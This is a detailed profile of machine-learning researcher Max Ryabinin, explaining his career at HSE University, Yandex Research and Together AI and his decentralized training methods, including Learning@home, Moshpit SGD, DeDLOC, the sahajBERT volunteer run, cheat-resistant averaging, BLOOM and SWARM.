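# Max Ryabinin: career and work from HSE University and Yandex Research to Together AI

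## Education, career and the problem he chose

Max Ryabinin is a machine-learning researcher who works on ways to train, adapt and run large neural networks with less hardware. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set from examples during training. He is VP of Model Shaping at Together AI, which sells computing power and tools for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. "Model shaping" is the company's name for adapting such models to customers' uses. Before that he worked in Moscow, at HSE University and at Yandex Research, the research group of the Russian technology company Yandex. There he mainly studied decentralized training, which means training one neural network on machines in many places, with slow links between them and no central cluster. Hivemind, an open-source library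 for decentralized training, grew out of his research.

Ryabinin earned a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics and information science at HSE in 2019 and a master's there in 2021, according to his HSE University staff page, *Max Ryabinin*. The page also lists him at the university since 2017, which is probably when HSE first employed him, since a four-year bachelor's course ending in 2019 would have begun in 2015. He did two early machine learning internships, one at Replika, which makes a chatbot companion, and one at the translation service Yandex Translate. The biography on his website doesn't date them. By October 2020 he was listing both Yandex and HSE as affiliations on his papers. He was a senior research scientist at Yandex Research, and in 2021–2022 he chaired the engineering and scaling working group of BigScience, an open collaboration that built a very large language model.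 He received his doctorate, formally the Russian degree of Candidate of Sciences, from HSE in July 2023.

From Yandex he went to Together AI. According to a 2026 conference biography, AI Engineer's *Max Ryabinin*, he joined as a Distinguished Research Scientist, then moved into research and development leadership and helped lead the company's engineering and research operations in Amsterdam. By June 2026 the staff list in Together AI's *About us* had him as VP of Model Shaping, though his website still gives the earlier title. He has kept up his earlier work on decentralized deep learning, and in 2025 he gave a keynote at a workshop on the subject at the International Conference on Learning Representations. The programme entry, *Keynote #4*, spells his name Maksim Riabinin.

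### Teaching

Ryabinin is a senior lecturer in HSE University's Joint Department with Yandex. A double affiliation like his is unremarkable given how closely the two institutions work together. According to HSE's *About the Department*, they began working together in 2008 and set up the department in 2011. In 2014 it became part of a Faculty of Computer Science that they founded jointly. Yandex is responsible for teaching bachelor's students to program in their first two years, and students in one master's specialization take courses at the Yandex School of Data Analysis. A joint laboratory that works with Yandex Research opened in 2020.

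In 2020/2021, the last year of his master's, Ryabinin was already listed by HSE University as teaching two courses, Deep Learning and Efficient Deep Learning Systems. Deep Learning is not on his list after 2022/2023. He continued to teach Efficient Deep Learning Systems, which began as an optional course.

Efficient Deep Learning Systems covers the engineering that most courses on neural networks leave out. According to HSE University's course description, students learn how to spread training over several graphics processors (GPUs) or servers, handle a model too big for one GPU, find the slow parts of a program, and put a finished model into service, instead of going over recurrent networks and dropout again. In 2022/2023, when Ryabinin taught it with three colleagues, the course received a "Best Course" label in three of HSE's categories. The syllabus has since shifted towards large models.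 The 2026 edition drops the week that the 2024 edition spent on tracking experiments and testing code, and has weeks on sharded training, in which machines divide up the stored model as well as the data, and on working out a program's performance from first principles. Ryabinin covered the core of this material in a seminar talk, *Distributed Deep Learning*, on 27 October 2021.

He was still teaching *Efficient Deep Learning Systems* in the 2025/2026 academic year, for which HSE University lists him as the only instructor. The 2026 conference biography describes his teaching in the past tense, but the university is the more direct source on its own timetable. The course runs in the third of the year's four modules, so the next edition, if there is one, would be in early 2027.

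### Early research on other subjects

Three of his early papers are about word representations, model ensembles and Russian grammar rather than scattered computers. Programs usually represent a word as a vector, a point in space. *Embedding Words in Non-Vector Space with Unsupervised Graph Learning* (Ryabinin, Popov and colleagues, 2020) made each word a node in a graph and measured the distance between two words by the shortest path between them. On one standard test of agreement with human judgements of similarity, the score rose from 46.1 for ordinary vectors to 58.6 for the better graph version, which took about three times as long to train. The gain on analogies was smaller, from 25.2% correct to 28.2%. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) dealt with ensembles, groups of models whose disagreement is a useful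 sign that an input is unfamiliar. Running a whole ensemble takes a lot of computation, so the paper trained one model to reproduce both the group's average answer and its spread. The existing method failed to converge with 1,000 image classes or with the 40,000 classes of a translation task, because its training focused on classes the ensemble had rated nearly impossible. A new training objective fixed that, and the single model's uncertainty estimates were competitive with the ensemble's. *RuCoLA* (Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues, 2022), which has Ryabinin as one of its six authors, presented a corpus of 13,445 Russian sentences, each labelled as acceptable Russian or not. The best model agreed with the labels 80.8% of the time and people 84.1%. Nearly all of that gap came from machine-written sentences; on examples from linguistics publications and grammar exams, both scored about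 83.5%.

### The problem of the thesis

The thesis, *Методы и проблемы децентрализованного глубинного обучения* (2023), or "Methods and problems of decentralized deep learning", begins with the cost of training large models. The most capable models of the time had tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Laboratories trained them on clusters of hundreds or thousands of specialized processors connected by a dedicated fast network. Renting just one of these processors for a month could cost several thousand dollars. A researcher without that kind of budget could not train a large model, and could not easily check or adapt the work of those who did. The best-known example was GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Ryabinin and Gusev (2020), in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, cite estimates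 of $4.6 million to $12 million for a single training run, on a cluster that cost more than $250 million.

The same $250 million would buy a hundred thousand desktop computers at $2,500 each, and Ryabinin and Gusev point out that their raw arithmetic power would far exceed the cluster's. People already own such machines and leave them unused for much of the day. The hard part, which the thesis addresses, is getting one training run to use that power. The thesis is based on three papers: the one with Gusev; *Moshpit SGD*; and *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* by Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021), on which Ryabinin is one of three authors with equal credit.

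Ryabinin also had in mind training on spare cloud servers, which companies rent out at a half to a third of the usual price on condition that they can take them back at any moment. A training method that keeps working as volunteers come and go should also keep working when these servers are withdrawn. This matters for judging the work because the thesis leaves open how best to recruit volunteers, and rented servers don't require any.

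### Borrowed machines

Volunteer computing means running one large computation on machines that many people lend, usually part-time and over home internet connections. Other sciences had done it for years. In April 2020 more than 700,000 volunteers in Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move, supplied 2.43 exaflops, or 2.43 billion billion arithmetic operations a second, by the figures in Diskin and colleagues. (The thesis credits a different project, BOINC, with being the first to reach an exaflop. That looks like a slip: Diskin and colleagues put BOINC at about 0.04 exaflops in March 2020.)

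Folding@home works because its tasks barely depend on one another. A volunteer's computer simulates a protein for a set number of frames, sends the result to a server and takes another task. If the computer drops out, only that task is lost, and another volunteer can redo it. Training a single neural network is much harder to divide this way, because each machine's work depends on what the others have just done. Ryabinin and Gusev planned for a thousand to a million ordinary PCs on connections of 100 megabits a second, with delays of 20 to 250 milliseconds, and expected 5–20% of the machines to fail at least once a day. With a thousand machines, 50 to 200 would fail every day, or roughly one every 7 to 29 minutes. A method that had to restart whenever a machine dropped out would get very little done.

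### Two ways to divide the training

In data-parallel training, each participating computer, or peer, holds a full copy of the model. If a hundred peers share a batch of 10,000 examples, each uses 100 of them to compute a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, used to adjust the model. The peers then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so their copies are still identical when the next batch begins.

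The trouble starts with the averaging. The peers can send everything to one machine, a parameter server, but then that machine's connection limits the entire run. Or they can use All-Reduce, a family of procedures that spreads the averaging evenly over all the machines, which suits identical computers in one building. But Diskin and colleagues found that in All-Reduce systems that let machines join and leave, one participant with a slow connection cuts the training speed by orders of magnitude.

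Slow network links can leave processors idle for most of a training run. For a model with one billion parameters, a gradient stored at 16 bits per number takes up 2 gigabytes, or 16 billion bits. Sending it once takes 160 seconds over a home connection of 100 megabits a second and 0.16 seconds over a cluster link of 100 gigabits a second. If each peer takes one second to compute its gradient and sends it before computing the next, sending takes up about 14% of the time in the cluster and more than 99% over home connections. Over 100,000 updates, sending would take about four and a half hours in the cluster and about 185 days over home connections, not counting the time for the averaged gradient to come back.

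The time here is spent sending data over the network, so faster processors would not help. Peers can exchange gradients less often, compress them into fewer bits, or divide the work so that they send something smaller than gradients.

Data-parallel training is also limited by memory, because every peer must hold the entire model. A home computer's GPU in 2020 had between 2 and 12 gigabytes of memory, while GPT-3's parameters alone take 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

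Pipeline-parallel training gets around this by dividing the model's layers among the machines. The first machine runs a group of examples through its layers and passes the intermediate results to the second, and so on down the chain. The corrections then travel back up the chain, and each machine adjusts only the layers it holds. To keep the machines from sitting idle, the system cuts each batch into smaller pieces, so that the second machine can work on one piece while the first starts on the next. The model can now be as large as the machines' combined memory. However, Ryabinin and Gusev note that in the basic version, training stops if any machine in the chain switches off. They also warn that existing systems of this type relied on a fast network between the machines.

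### Finding one another without a server

A group of volunteers also needs to know who is online and who holds which part of the model. A central server could keep the list, but somebody would have to pay for it, and the whole run would depend on it. The alternative is a distributed hash table, an address book spread over many machines. BitTorrent, the file-sharing system, uses one called Kademlia.

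In Kademlia, every machine and every entry in the address book has a number, and the machines whose numbers are closest to an entry's number store it. To find an entry, a machine contacts the closest machine it has an address for, which sends back the addresses of machines closer still, and the search continues until it reaches one that has the entry. Each machine needs the addresses of only a few others, and the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so a search among a million machines takes about twenty steps. Because several machines keep a copy of each entry, the address book survives when a few of them drop out. It works well enough for small facts such as addresses, but each lookup still takes several trips across the internet, each of which adds delay.

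## Training one model on volunteers' computers, 2020–2022

### Learning@home and its grid of experts

Ryabinin's first method, Learning@home, was for models too large to fit on any one volunteer's computer. He built it in 2020 with Anton Gusev, an independent researcher. It uses a mixture of experts, a network layer made of many sub-networks called experts. A small network called the gating function scores the experts for each input. Only the few with the highest scores process the input, and the layer returns a weighted average of their outputs. Other researchers had already trained mixtures with thousands of experts, but on central infrastructure. Ryabinin and Gusev put the experts on volunteers' machines and used a distributed hash table to find them.

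A mixture copes with failures better than a pipeline does. Suppose an input goes to four experts with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the expert with weight 0.3 doesn't reply in time. The system drops it and divides the other weights by 0.7 so that they add up to 1 again, which gives about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Because experts drop out like this throughout training, Ryabinin and Gusev expected them to develop overlapping skills, which would make losing any one of them less serious.

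Scoring a million experts one at a time would be slow, and no volunteer could keep an up-to-date list of them. So each expert gets a place in a grid, and the gating function scores the rows and columns. An expert's score is its row's score plus its column's score. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 has room for a million experts, but the gating function produces only 2,000 scores. Some places in the grid will be empty because volunteers leave or haven't arrived yet, so the hash table records which columns are in use in each row. A machine picks the few highest-scoring rows, looks up their occupied columns, adds the column scores, and contacts the experts with the highest totals.

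All this takes time over the internet, so each machine works on many batches at once instead of waiting for one to finish. But some gradients are then stale, meaning other machines have changed the parameters since the calculation began. Staleness affects a mixture of experts less than an ordinary network, because two batches often go to different experts.

To test Learning@home's speed, Ryabinin and Gusev divided a model of 224 blocks among four GPUs and added artificial delays. With delays approaching 200 milliseconds, the system trained nearly as fast as without them, while ordinary pipeline training slowed sharply. Tests on three rented GPUs in the western and eastern United States and western Europe gave similar results, with an average delay of 92 milliseconds. Finding the best four experts took 317 milliseconds with 100 nodes in the hash table, 528 with 1,000 and 764 with 10,000.

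Ryabinin and Gusev also trained small models with experts that failed to respond to 10% of requests at random. A language model with 256 experts still learned despite these failures and an average delay of one second. It did better with the failures than without them, which they attributed to the failures keeping it from memorizing a small training text. The tests were small and partly simulated, and no volunteers took part. Nobody had yet shown that the method could train a large, useful model.

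The Hivemind library began with this project. Ryabinin and Gusev published their code and promised to keep developing it in the open, and Hivemind's documentation still has Learning@home in its web address. According to his 2026 conference biography, Ryabinin is one of Hivemind's creators. Students of the Yandex School of Data Analysis helped run the "first truly collaborative experiments", according to the Learning@home acknowledgements in the documentation.

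### Moshpit SGD: averaging in small groups

Learning@home requires a mixture of experts. If a model is small enough for every peer to hold, data-parallel training is simpler, but the peers then need a reliable way to average their results. All-Reduce, one way to do this, stalls if a single peer fails. Suppose 1,024 peers each have a 0.5% chance of failing during a round. The chance that none fails is 0.995 to the power of 1,024, or about 0.6%, so they would need around 170 attempts on average to complete the round. In gossip, an older alternative, each peer averages with only a few neighbours. This tolerates failures, but information spreads slowly through the network.

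Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues (2021), in *Moshpit SGD*, ran All-Reduce in small groups instead and changed the groups after every round. Eduard Gorbunov, then at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, shared equal credit with Ryabinin. Take nine peers in a 3 by 3 grid, holding the numbers 1 to 9:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
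| Row 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In round one, the peers in each row average their numbers, so those in row 1 all hold 2, those in row 2 hold 5 and those in row 3 hold 8. In round two, the peers in each column do the same. Every column contains 2, 5 and 8, so all nine peers end up with 5, the exact average, without forming a group larger than three. If one peer fails, only its own group misses a round. At the failure rate above, there is an 85% chance that no peer fails in a group of 32.

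The peers don't need a central coordinator to keep track of the grid. Within a group, each peer averages a different slice of the model, and the number of its slice becomes the number of the group it joins next. Peers that have just averaged together therefore go to different groups. They look up the other peers in their new group in the hash table.

The peers reach the exact average only when the grid is full and none of them fails. Otherwise they get closer to it with each round. Ryabinin and colleagues calculated the rate for a simpler version in which *N* peers split at random into *r* groups. Each round multiplies the expected squared error by (*r* − 1)/*N* + *r*/*N*². For 1,024 peers in 32 groups, this factor is about 0.03, so two rounds leave less than 0.1% of the original error.

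Ryabinin and his colleagues first tested Moshpit SGD on image recognition, using 81 GPUs of three types in two data centres and an office, with added network delays. It reached 75% accuracy 1.3 times as fast as the best gossip method. They then trained ALBERT-large, a language model with 18 million parameters, on spare GPUs rented cheaply on three continents, with between 30 and 66 active at any time. This was 1.5 times as fast as ordinary training on one server with eight V100 data-centre GPUs, and the hourly rent was lower. But the full set of 66 had almost three times the server's raw computing power, and much of that power was either wasted or missing because machines had dropped out. They left training with volunteers to future work.

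### DeDLOC: giving each peer a suitable job

Volunteers' machines differ in speed and reliability. In 2021 Diskin and colleagues designed DeDLOC (Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations) to train one model on whatever machines were available.

As in the ALBERT test on rented GPUs, peers using DeDLOC update the model only after they have together processed a fixed number of examples, which was 4,096 in the main volunteer run. Each peer accumulates gradients at its own pace, and when the total reaches 4,096 examples, the peers average their gradients and make one update. With more peers online, the batch fills sooner but stays the same size. If a peer leaves, the others make up for the examples it didn't finish. Training should therefore go much as it would on a cluster, however many people take part.

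A peer can compute gradients, average other peers' gradients or do both. DeDLOC chooses by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem in which the goal and the limits are all sums of the unknowns. The inputs are each peer's computing speed, its upload and download speeds, and the speed of the connection between each pair of peers. The goal is to make as many adjustments per second as possible, which means maximizing the smaller of two rates:

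- *C*/*B*, where *C* is the number of examples that the computing peers process per second and *B* is the batch size;
- *A*/*P*, where *A* is how many averaged numbers per second reach the slowest peer and *P* is the number of parameters.

If the peers can compute a batch in 40 seconds but need 60 to average its gradients, faster computing won't help. The program may then stop a peer with a weak processor and a good connection from computing, so that it can use all its bandwidth for averaging. Each peer solves the same problem independently about twice a minute, taking under 50 milliseconds each time. To save more time, the peers average one batch's gradients while computing the next, which means they use gradients that are one step out of date.

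Diskin and colleagues compared DeDLOC's averaging times with those of All-Reduce, where all machines share the work equally, and of a single parameter server. The table gives each method's time as a multiple of DeDLOC's on the same hardware.

| Hardware | All-Reduce | Parameter server |
|---|---|---|
| 8 servers at 1 gigabit a second | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 16 workstations at 0.2 gigabits a second | 1.0 | 7.5 |
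| All 24 of these machines | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| The 16 workstations and one machine at 2.5 gigabits a second | 1.7 | 1.0 |

DeDLOC had no advantage over All-Reduce on identical machines, but it was faster on mixed hardware. Adding the eight fast servers to the workstations made All-Reduce about 7% slower but cut DeDLOC's averaging time by 44%.

In a test with 16 GPUs, replacing fast links with links of 50 to 200 megabits a second made training about 2.5 times slower. Using DeDLOC's division of labour and adding four machines for averaging and eight part-time peers brought training back to 74% of its original speed.

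Home computers are also often behind routers that block incoming connections. DeDLOC has peers help one another open a direct connection, or pass the data through a third peer if that fails. New volunteers can start training on the first examples while the rest of the dataset downloads. The system needs at least one stable machine online at all times so that new volunteers can join, but a cheap server without a GPU is enough.

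DeDLOC can also average in small groups, as Moshpit does. Diskin and colleagues expected that with several hundred volunteers, most rounds would include at least one peer with network trouble. But in their experiments serious failures were very rare, and averaging across all peers at once was always the best choice. The volunteer run therefore didn't test the method Ryabinin and Gorbunov had designed to handle failures.

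### The sahajBERT run

In May 2021 the team tried DeDLOC with real volunteers, working with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and Neuropark, an online community. They set out to train a language model for Bengali, which has more than 230 million native speakers but had few models of its own. According to Hugging Face's call for volunteers, *Collaborative Training Experiment of an Albert Model for Bengali*, participants needed only an account with Google Colab, which lets people use GPUs for free. Bengali speakers could also help by checking how the software split up words and sentences. The participants chose the model's name, sahajBERT, in a poll.

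Forty volunteers, 30 of them Bengali speakers, contributed 91 devices, and the organizers added 16 rented cloud GPUs. Usually 15 to 35 devices were active at once, depending on the time of day. The average volunteer device used 6.95 gigabytes of network traffic an hour, about as much as high-quality video streaming. Training took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as the team's comparison run on eight V100s. According to a caption in BigDATAwire's *An All-Volunteer Deep Learning Army* (2021), the two runs took about the same time, but the article itself also gives the 1.8 figure. Per adjustment, the two runs learned at almost the same rate.

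Volunteers contributed very unequal amounts of computing time to Neuropark's *sahajBERT*. The leaderboard on the model's page lists contributions ranging from under seven minutes to almost 12 days, and the top ten contributors supplied about 70% of the total. Together, the volunteers supplied roughly 2,400 hours. The 16 rented GPUs supplied about 3,070 hours if they ran for the whole eight days. The run showed that volunteers' machines could help train a good model, but rented hardware may have supplied more than half of the computing time.

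The team compared sahajBERT with XLM-R, a 100-language model trained on 500 data-centre GPUs, and with two smaller models that covered Bengali.

| Model | Recognizing names (F1 score) | Classifying news (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT | 95.45 | 91.97 |
| XLM-R | 96.48 | 90.05 |
| IndicBERT | 92.52 | 74.46 |
| bnRoBERTa | 82.32 | 80.94 |

sahajBERT did slightly worse than XLM-R on names and slightly better on news, with 17 million parameters to XLM-R's 560 million. Its small size also made the run much easier. It has the ALBERT design, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, so peers have far fewer numbers to send for the amount of computing they do. A model of the same depth without this reuse would have put a much heavier load on home connections.

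Fourteen volunteers then trained sahajBERT-XL, a version about four times as large, in 22 days, using both GPUs and TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Training kept failing at first because the two types of chip used different 16-bit number formats, so the team switched the TPUs to 32 bits. The larger model scored 96.59 on names and 92.91 on news, ahead of XLM-R on both, though the lead on names was within the margin of error. The team had the resources to train it only once.

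Diskin and colleagues left open how best to recruit volunteers, but wrote that organizers would have to consider what people could contribute and why they would want a particular model. Their own project had daily progress messages, a leaderboard and a language community with an obvious use for the result. They didn't test whether people would volunteer for a less appealing project.

### Who did what, and Michael Diskin's career

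According to the paper's list of contributions, Ryabinin designed and led the research, wrote the first code for training ALBERT on cloud machines, supervised the software development and reviewed the others' code. Michael Diskin worked out the optimization problem for assigning jobs to peers, ran the ALBERT experiments, analysed the costs and built the dashboards where volunteers could follow their progress. Alexander Borzunov and Hugging Face's Lucile Saulnier designed and built the login system. All four managed the sahajBERT run, answering participants' questions and investigating errors. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face came up with the idea of training with a community, and Alexey Bukhtiyarov wrote the core training procedure.

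Diskin earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at HSE between 2015 and 2020, according to *Michael Diskin*, a profile by Harbour.Space, a university where he has taught. He worked at Huawei for about five months before joining Yandex Research in February 2021. He left for Rask AI in December 2022, and since January 2024 he has led research and development on large language models at the Russian online retailer Wildberries. HSE University's *Michael Diskin* lists him as a visiting lecturer, with a seminar for master's students in 2025/2026.

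### The case for crowdsourcing, and its risks

Ryabinin and Gusev had set out the reasons for this work in 2020. A model a thousand times the size of GPT-3, they wrote, would need 300 to 600 terabytes of storage. They argued that few laboratories could afford a cluster to train one, but a researcher with a promising idea could ask the public for computing power. Several laboratories could also pool their machines, or people could earn the right to use a model by helping to train it.

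In September 2021, Ryabinin told BigDATAwire that the goal was to train models the size of GPT-3 or larger, but that DeDLOC's limit was probably about one billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

The 2020 paper also listed several possible harms of crowdsourced training, including that volunteers would favour exciting or fashionable projects. A program that played games or helped fight a pandemic would attract more volunteers than one for soil science, so the public's preferences would replace those of funders. sahajBERT is some evidence that volunteers will support a language that large laboratories have neglected, but Bengali has far more potential supporters than soil science does.

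Criminals could also take over a legitimate project, or use the software to train models on hacked computers without the owners' knowledge, as they already did to mine cryptocurrency. Many participants in one area might also cause network congestion or outages, since the tests of Learning@home used 100 to 200 megabits a second, as much as a typical home connection in a large city could carry. Ryabinin and Gusev suggested using fewer bits for each number sent, and expected better infrastructure to solve the problem eventually. Training sahajBERT used only about 15 megabits a second (6.95 gigabytes an hour), but it was a small model.

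Malicious participants were a more direct threat to training. A single expert that returned nonsense could spoil the whole network's output and damage other experts through the corrections it sent them. In ordinary data-parallel training, one peer can ruin the average by sending enormous numbers, and faulty hardware can do the same.

### Training with people who may cheat

The sahajBERT organizers kept a list of approved participants, who had to log in with a Hugging Face account. Training Transformers Together, a public demonstration that Borzunov, Ryabinin and others organized later in 2021, describes how moderators can respond to bad gradients by removing the sender from the list and restoring an earlier saved copy of the model. This method depends on moderators to screen participants and notice the damage.

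*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), by Gorbunov, Borzunov, Diskin and Ryabinin, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. It presents a method meant to work without trust in any participant. The method limits the damage a peer can do in one step, and then catches peers who keep cheating.

To limit the damage, the peers replace the ordinary average with a clipped one. In an ordinary average, a gradient that is a thousand times too large pulls the result towards itself a thousand times too hard. Clipping limits how hard each gradient can pull, and the result is the point where all the pulls cancel out.

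To catch cheats, the peers go through the following steps:

1. Each peer publishes a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that would change if the gradient did.
2. After the peers have averaged, they jointly draw a random number that none of them can predict or control. It picks some peers as validators and decides whom each will check.
3. A validator recomputes the other peer's gradient. It can do this because the training data are public and everyone knows which examples each peer had to use.
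4. If the fingerprints don't match, the validator makes an accusation. Everyone else then repeats the calculation, and they ban the accused peer if the accusation is true or the validator if it is false.

Peers could also cheat when averaging other peers' gradients. To detect this, every peer publishes a number for each slice of the average. The number is the difference between the peer's own gradient and the average, clipped to a maximum size and measured along a random direction. If a slice was averaged correctly, its numbers add up to zero. The peers learn the direction only after the averages are fixed, so a cheater can't tailor a false average to pass the check.

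If a peer refuses to send its data, there may be no proof of who is at fault. A peer can then demand another's removal, but has to leave as well. This can't help a malicious minority take over. If seven of 16 peers are malicious and one of them uses the rule against an honest peer, six of the remaining 14 are malicious, a slightly smaller share than before.

The checks add little traffic for a large model because the extra messages depend on the number of peers, not the number of parameters. In the main image-recognition test, seven of 16 peers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. The others usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong clipping and two validators, which used an eighth of the computing power, the model recovered from every attack Gorbunov and colleagues tried. One validator was enough except against attackers who worked together and kept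 their false gradients within the normal range. When nobody attacked, strong clipping lowered accuracy by 0.6%. The method also worked for ALBERT-large with seven malicious peers out of 16, and in another test with 64 machines.

The method's guarantees hold only if fewer than half of the peers are malicious. Every peer must also have access to all the training data, so hospitals, for example, couldn't use the method to train on private records. The proofs cover a group that can shrink but not grow, whereas a volunteer project needs to admit new people, and one person might join under hundreds of false names. Gorbunov and colleagues suggested making newcomers compute correct gradients for a long time before their work counts. This heuristic ties a person's influence to their computing power instead of their number of accounts, but it lacks the same guarantees, and someone with enough machines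 could still gain a majority. The researchers tested the method only against attacks they simulated themselves, and they acknowledged that projects open to strangers would need more engineering before they were practical.

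## BigScience, SWARM and Petals: building and sharing larger models, 2021–2023

### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience was an open research collaboration that set out to train a very large language model and release it to the public. It began with a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and grew from a core of Hugging Face staff and French language researchers. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) report in *BigScience* that it lasted a year and a half. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds of them contributed directly to the project's releases, according to Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) in *BLOOM*. Participants worked in 30 groups on subjects including data law, carbon emissions and medical text. The main result was BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model covering 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

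Ryabinin chaired BigScience's Engineering and Scaling group. According to the project's *Working Groups* document, the group was responsible for solving the technical problems of training on several hundred GPUs and making the best use of the computing budget. Chairs coordinated the work, organized decisions, wrote regular summaries and kept introductory material ready for newcomers. If nobody else was active, they had to do the bare minimum themselves. Ryabinin describes himself on his website as "the chair", but *Working Groups* lists him, Minjia Zhang and someone who went by Yozh as chairs. The group's own page, *Engineering scaling*, lists only Yozh and Ryabinin as chairs and has fewer members, so Zhang probably became a chair later. France restricted who could use the supercomputer, so members didn't automatically get access, and chairing the group didn't have to involve running the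 training.

Le Scao and colleagues list Ryabinin among 28 people under "Engineering", the category for contributors to the code and infrastructure used to train BLOOM. He isn't among their "major contributors", the people without whom BLOOM wouldn't have happened or who gave the project more than a fifth of their time. In *Publications*, Ryabinin lists the paper with 390 authors. It's fair to say he helped coordinate the engineering and contributed to it, but neither the paper nor the working-group pages connect him with any particular part of the system.

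### Why volunteers could not have trained BLOOM

The engineers trained BLOOM on Jean Zay for about three and a half months, using 384 A100 data-centre GPUs in 48 servers. They combined data and pipeline parallelism with tensor parallelism, which splits a single layer among several GPUs. Those GPUs have to exchange results after every layer, so tensor parallelism only works over very fast connections. The fastest configuration reached half of the GPUs' theoretical peak speed.

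One or two GPUs failed each week. Four spare servers were ready to take over, and the system saved a copy of the model every three hours, so Le Scao and colleagues lost little time to these failures. A software bug and a shortage of disk space caused longer stoppages of 5 to 10 hours. Before the main run, tests with a 104-billion-parameter model had kept breaking down, which the team blamed on a 16-bit number format that couldn't hold large enough values. Switching to a different 16-bit format solved the problem.

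BigScience let people around the world help design a large model, but training it still took a supercomputer. No volunteers' computers were used, and the job was far beyond them. BLOOM needed 1,082,990 GPU hours, more than 400 times the roughly 2,400 hours that volunteers had supplied to train sahajBERT in 2021, mostly on slower GPUs. Each of Jean Zay's servers had four network links of 100 gigabits a second, together 4,000 times as fast as a 100-megabit home connection. If 5% of 384 home computers had failed each day, the lowest rate Ryabinin and Gusev had planned for in 2020, the run would have lost about 19 a day instead of one or two a week. Ryabinin himself had put DeDLOC's limit at about one billion parameters.

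### SWARM: pipelines that can lose a machine

*SWARM Parallelism* (2023), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, was an attempt to raise that limit. Ryabinin and Tim Dettmers, then at the University of Washington, shared equal credit for the paper, which they wrote with Diskin and Borzunov. DeDLOC required every peer to hold the whole model, and Learning@home worked only for a mixture of experts. SWARM instead divides an ordinary model into a pipeline, with several interchangeable peers at each stage so that one failed or slow machine doesn't hold up all the others.

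Suppose a model has 48 layers in three stages, with ten peers at each stage. All ten peers at stage one hold the same 16 layers with the same parameters. A small program called a trainer, which needs no GPU, takes a few training examples and looks in a distributed hash table to find the peers serving stage one. For each peer, it keeps a running total of the time spent on past requests, and it sends the examples to the peer with the lowest total. A peer that takes one second per request therefore gets twice as many requests as a peer that takes two. The trainer then chooses peers for stages two and three in the same way. The next examples may take a different route.

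If a peer doesn't respond, the trainer sends the examples to another peer at the same stage. It ignores the unresponsive peer until that peer announces itself in the hash table again, which peers do every few minutes. Trainers also come to favor nearby peers without a map of the network, because distant peers take longer to respond.

The corrections travel back through the stages, and each peer adds up the gradients for its own layers. When the peers at a stage have enough, they average their gradients and update their parameters. They don't have to send gradients for the other stages.

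One stage may still lose more peers than the rest and slow down the others. At regular intervals, every five minutes in the main run, the peers compare how much work is waiting at each stage. A peer from the least busy stage then moves to the busiest one and downloads that stage's current parameters from the peers already there. New peers join the stage that most needs them. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working peer.

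Ryabinin and colleagues tested these moves in a simulation, using a 32-hour record of rented GPUs coming and going. Without moves, the pipeline's speed in the last hour was 45% of the best possible. Moving a peer every five minutes raised that to 89%, and every minute to 92%.

### Why larger layers need relatively less network

Pipeline peers send one another activations, the intermediate results for the examples they are processing. As a layer gets wider, meaning it uses more numbers to represent each token (a word or piece of a word), its computation grows faster than the amount of data it sends. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices, which takes about *n*³ operations, and then sends *n*² numbers. Doubling *n* means eight times as much computing but only four times as much to send, so the peer computes twice as long for every number it sends. Ryabinin and colleagues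 call this the square-cube law.

In Transformers, the design behind most language models, the main calculations grow with the square of a layer's width, while the activations sent between GPUs grow in proportion to the width. A layer three times as wide therefore needs about nine times the computing and three times the traffic. Ryabinin and colleagues checked this on V100 GPUs connected at 500 megabits a second. The table shows the share of time the GPUs were busy.

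| Layer size | No added delay | 100-millisecond delay |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, a small language model | 18% | 3% |
| "xxlarge", 4,096 numbers wide | 32% | 15% |
| GPT-3, 12,288 numbers wide | 82% | 60% |

A network too slow to make dividing a small model worthwhile can therefore be fast enough for a much larger one. The law doesn't apply to averaging gradients, because the number of gradients grows with the number of parameters.

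SWARM did best against existing systems when layers were wide and network delays were long. With four GPT-3-sized layers and delays of around 100 milliseconds, it took 187 minutes to process a large batch. GPipe, a standard pipeline system, took 218 minutes. ZeRO-Offload, which runs the whole model on each machine and keeps part of it in ordinary memory, took 273. With the narrower "xxlarge" layers, SWARM took 48 minutes and GPipe 109, but ZeRO-Offload took 34. SWARM was also slightly slower than GPipe when the network had no added delay. Ryabinin and colleagues made these comparisons on identical, reliable machines because the older systems couldn't train on anything else.

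### The run on 400 rented GPUs

For their main experiment, Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model with 1.01 billion parameters on 400 T4s, low-power data-centre GPUs rented as spare cloud capacity. Each of the model's three stages reused a single layer's parameters 16 times, so the model took as much computation as one with 13 billion parameters, but peers had far fewer gradients to exchange. The peers also compressed activations and gradients to 8 bits per number. Over about four weeks, the model learned at a similar rate to one trained conventionally on 128 A100s.

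The 400 GPUs processed 17.6 examples a second, 92% of what Ryabinin and colleagues estimated for a perfect network. That result depended heavily on reusing the layers. With a normal Transformer, in which each layer has its own parameters, the same GPUs processed 8.8 examples a second, or 46% of the estimate.

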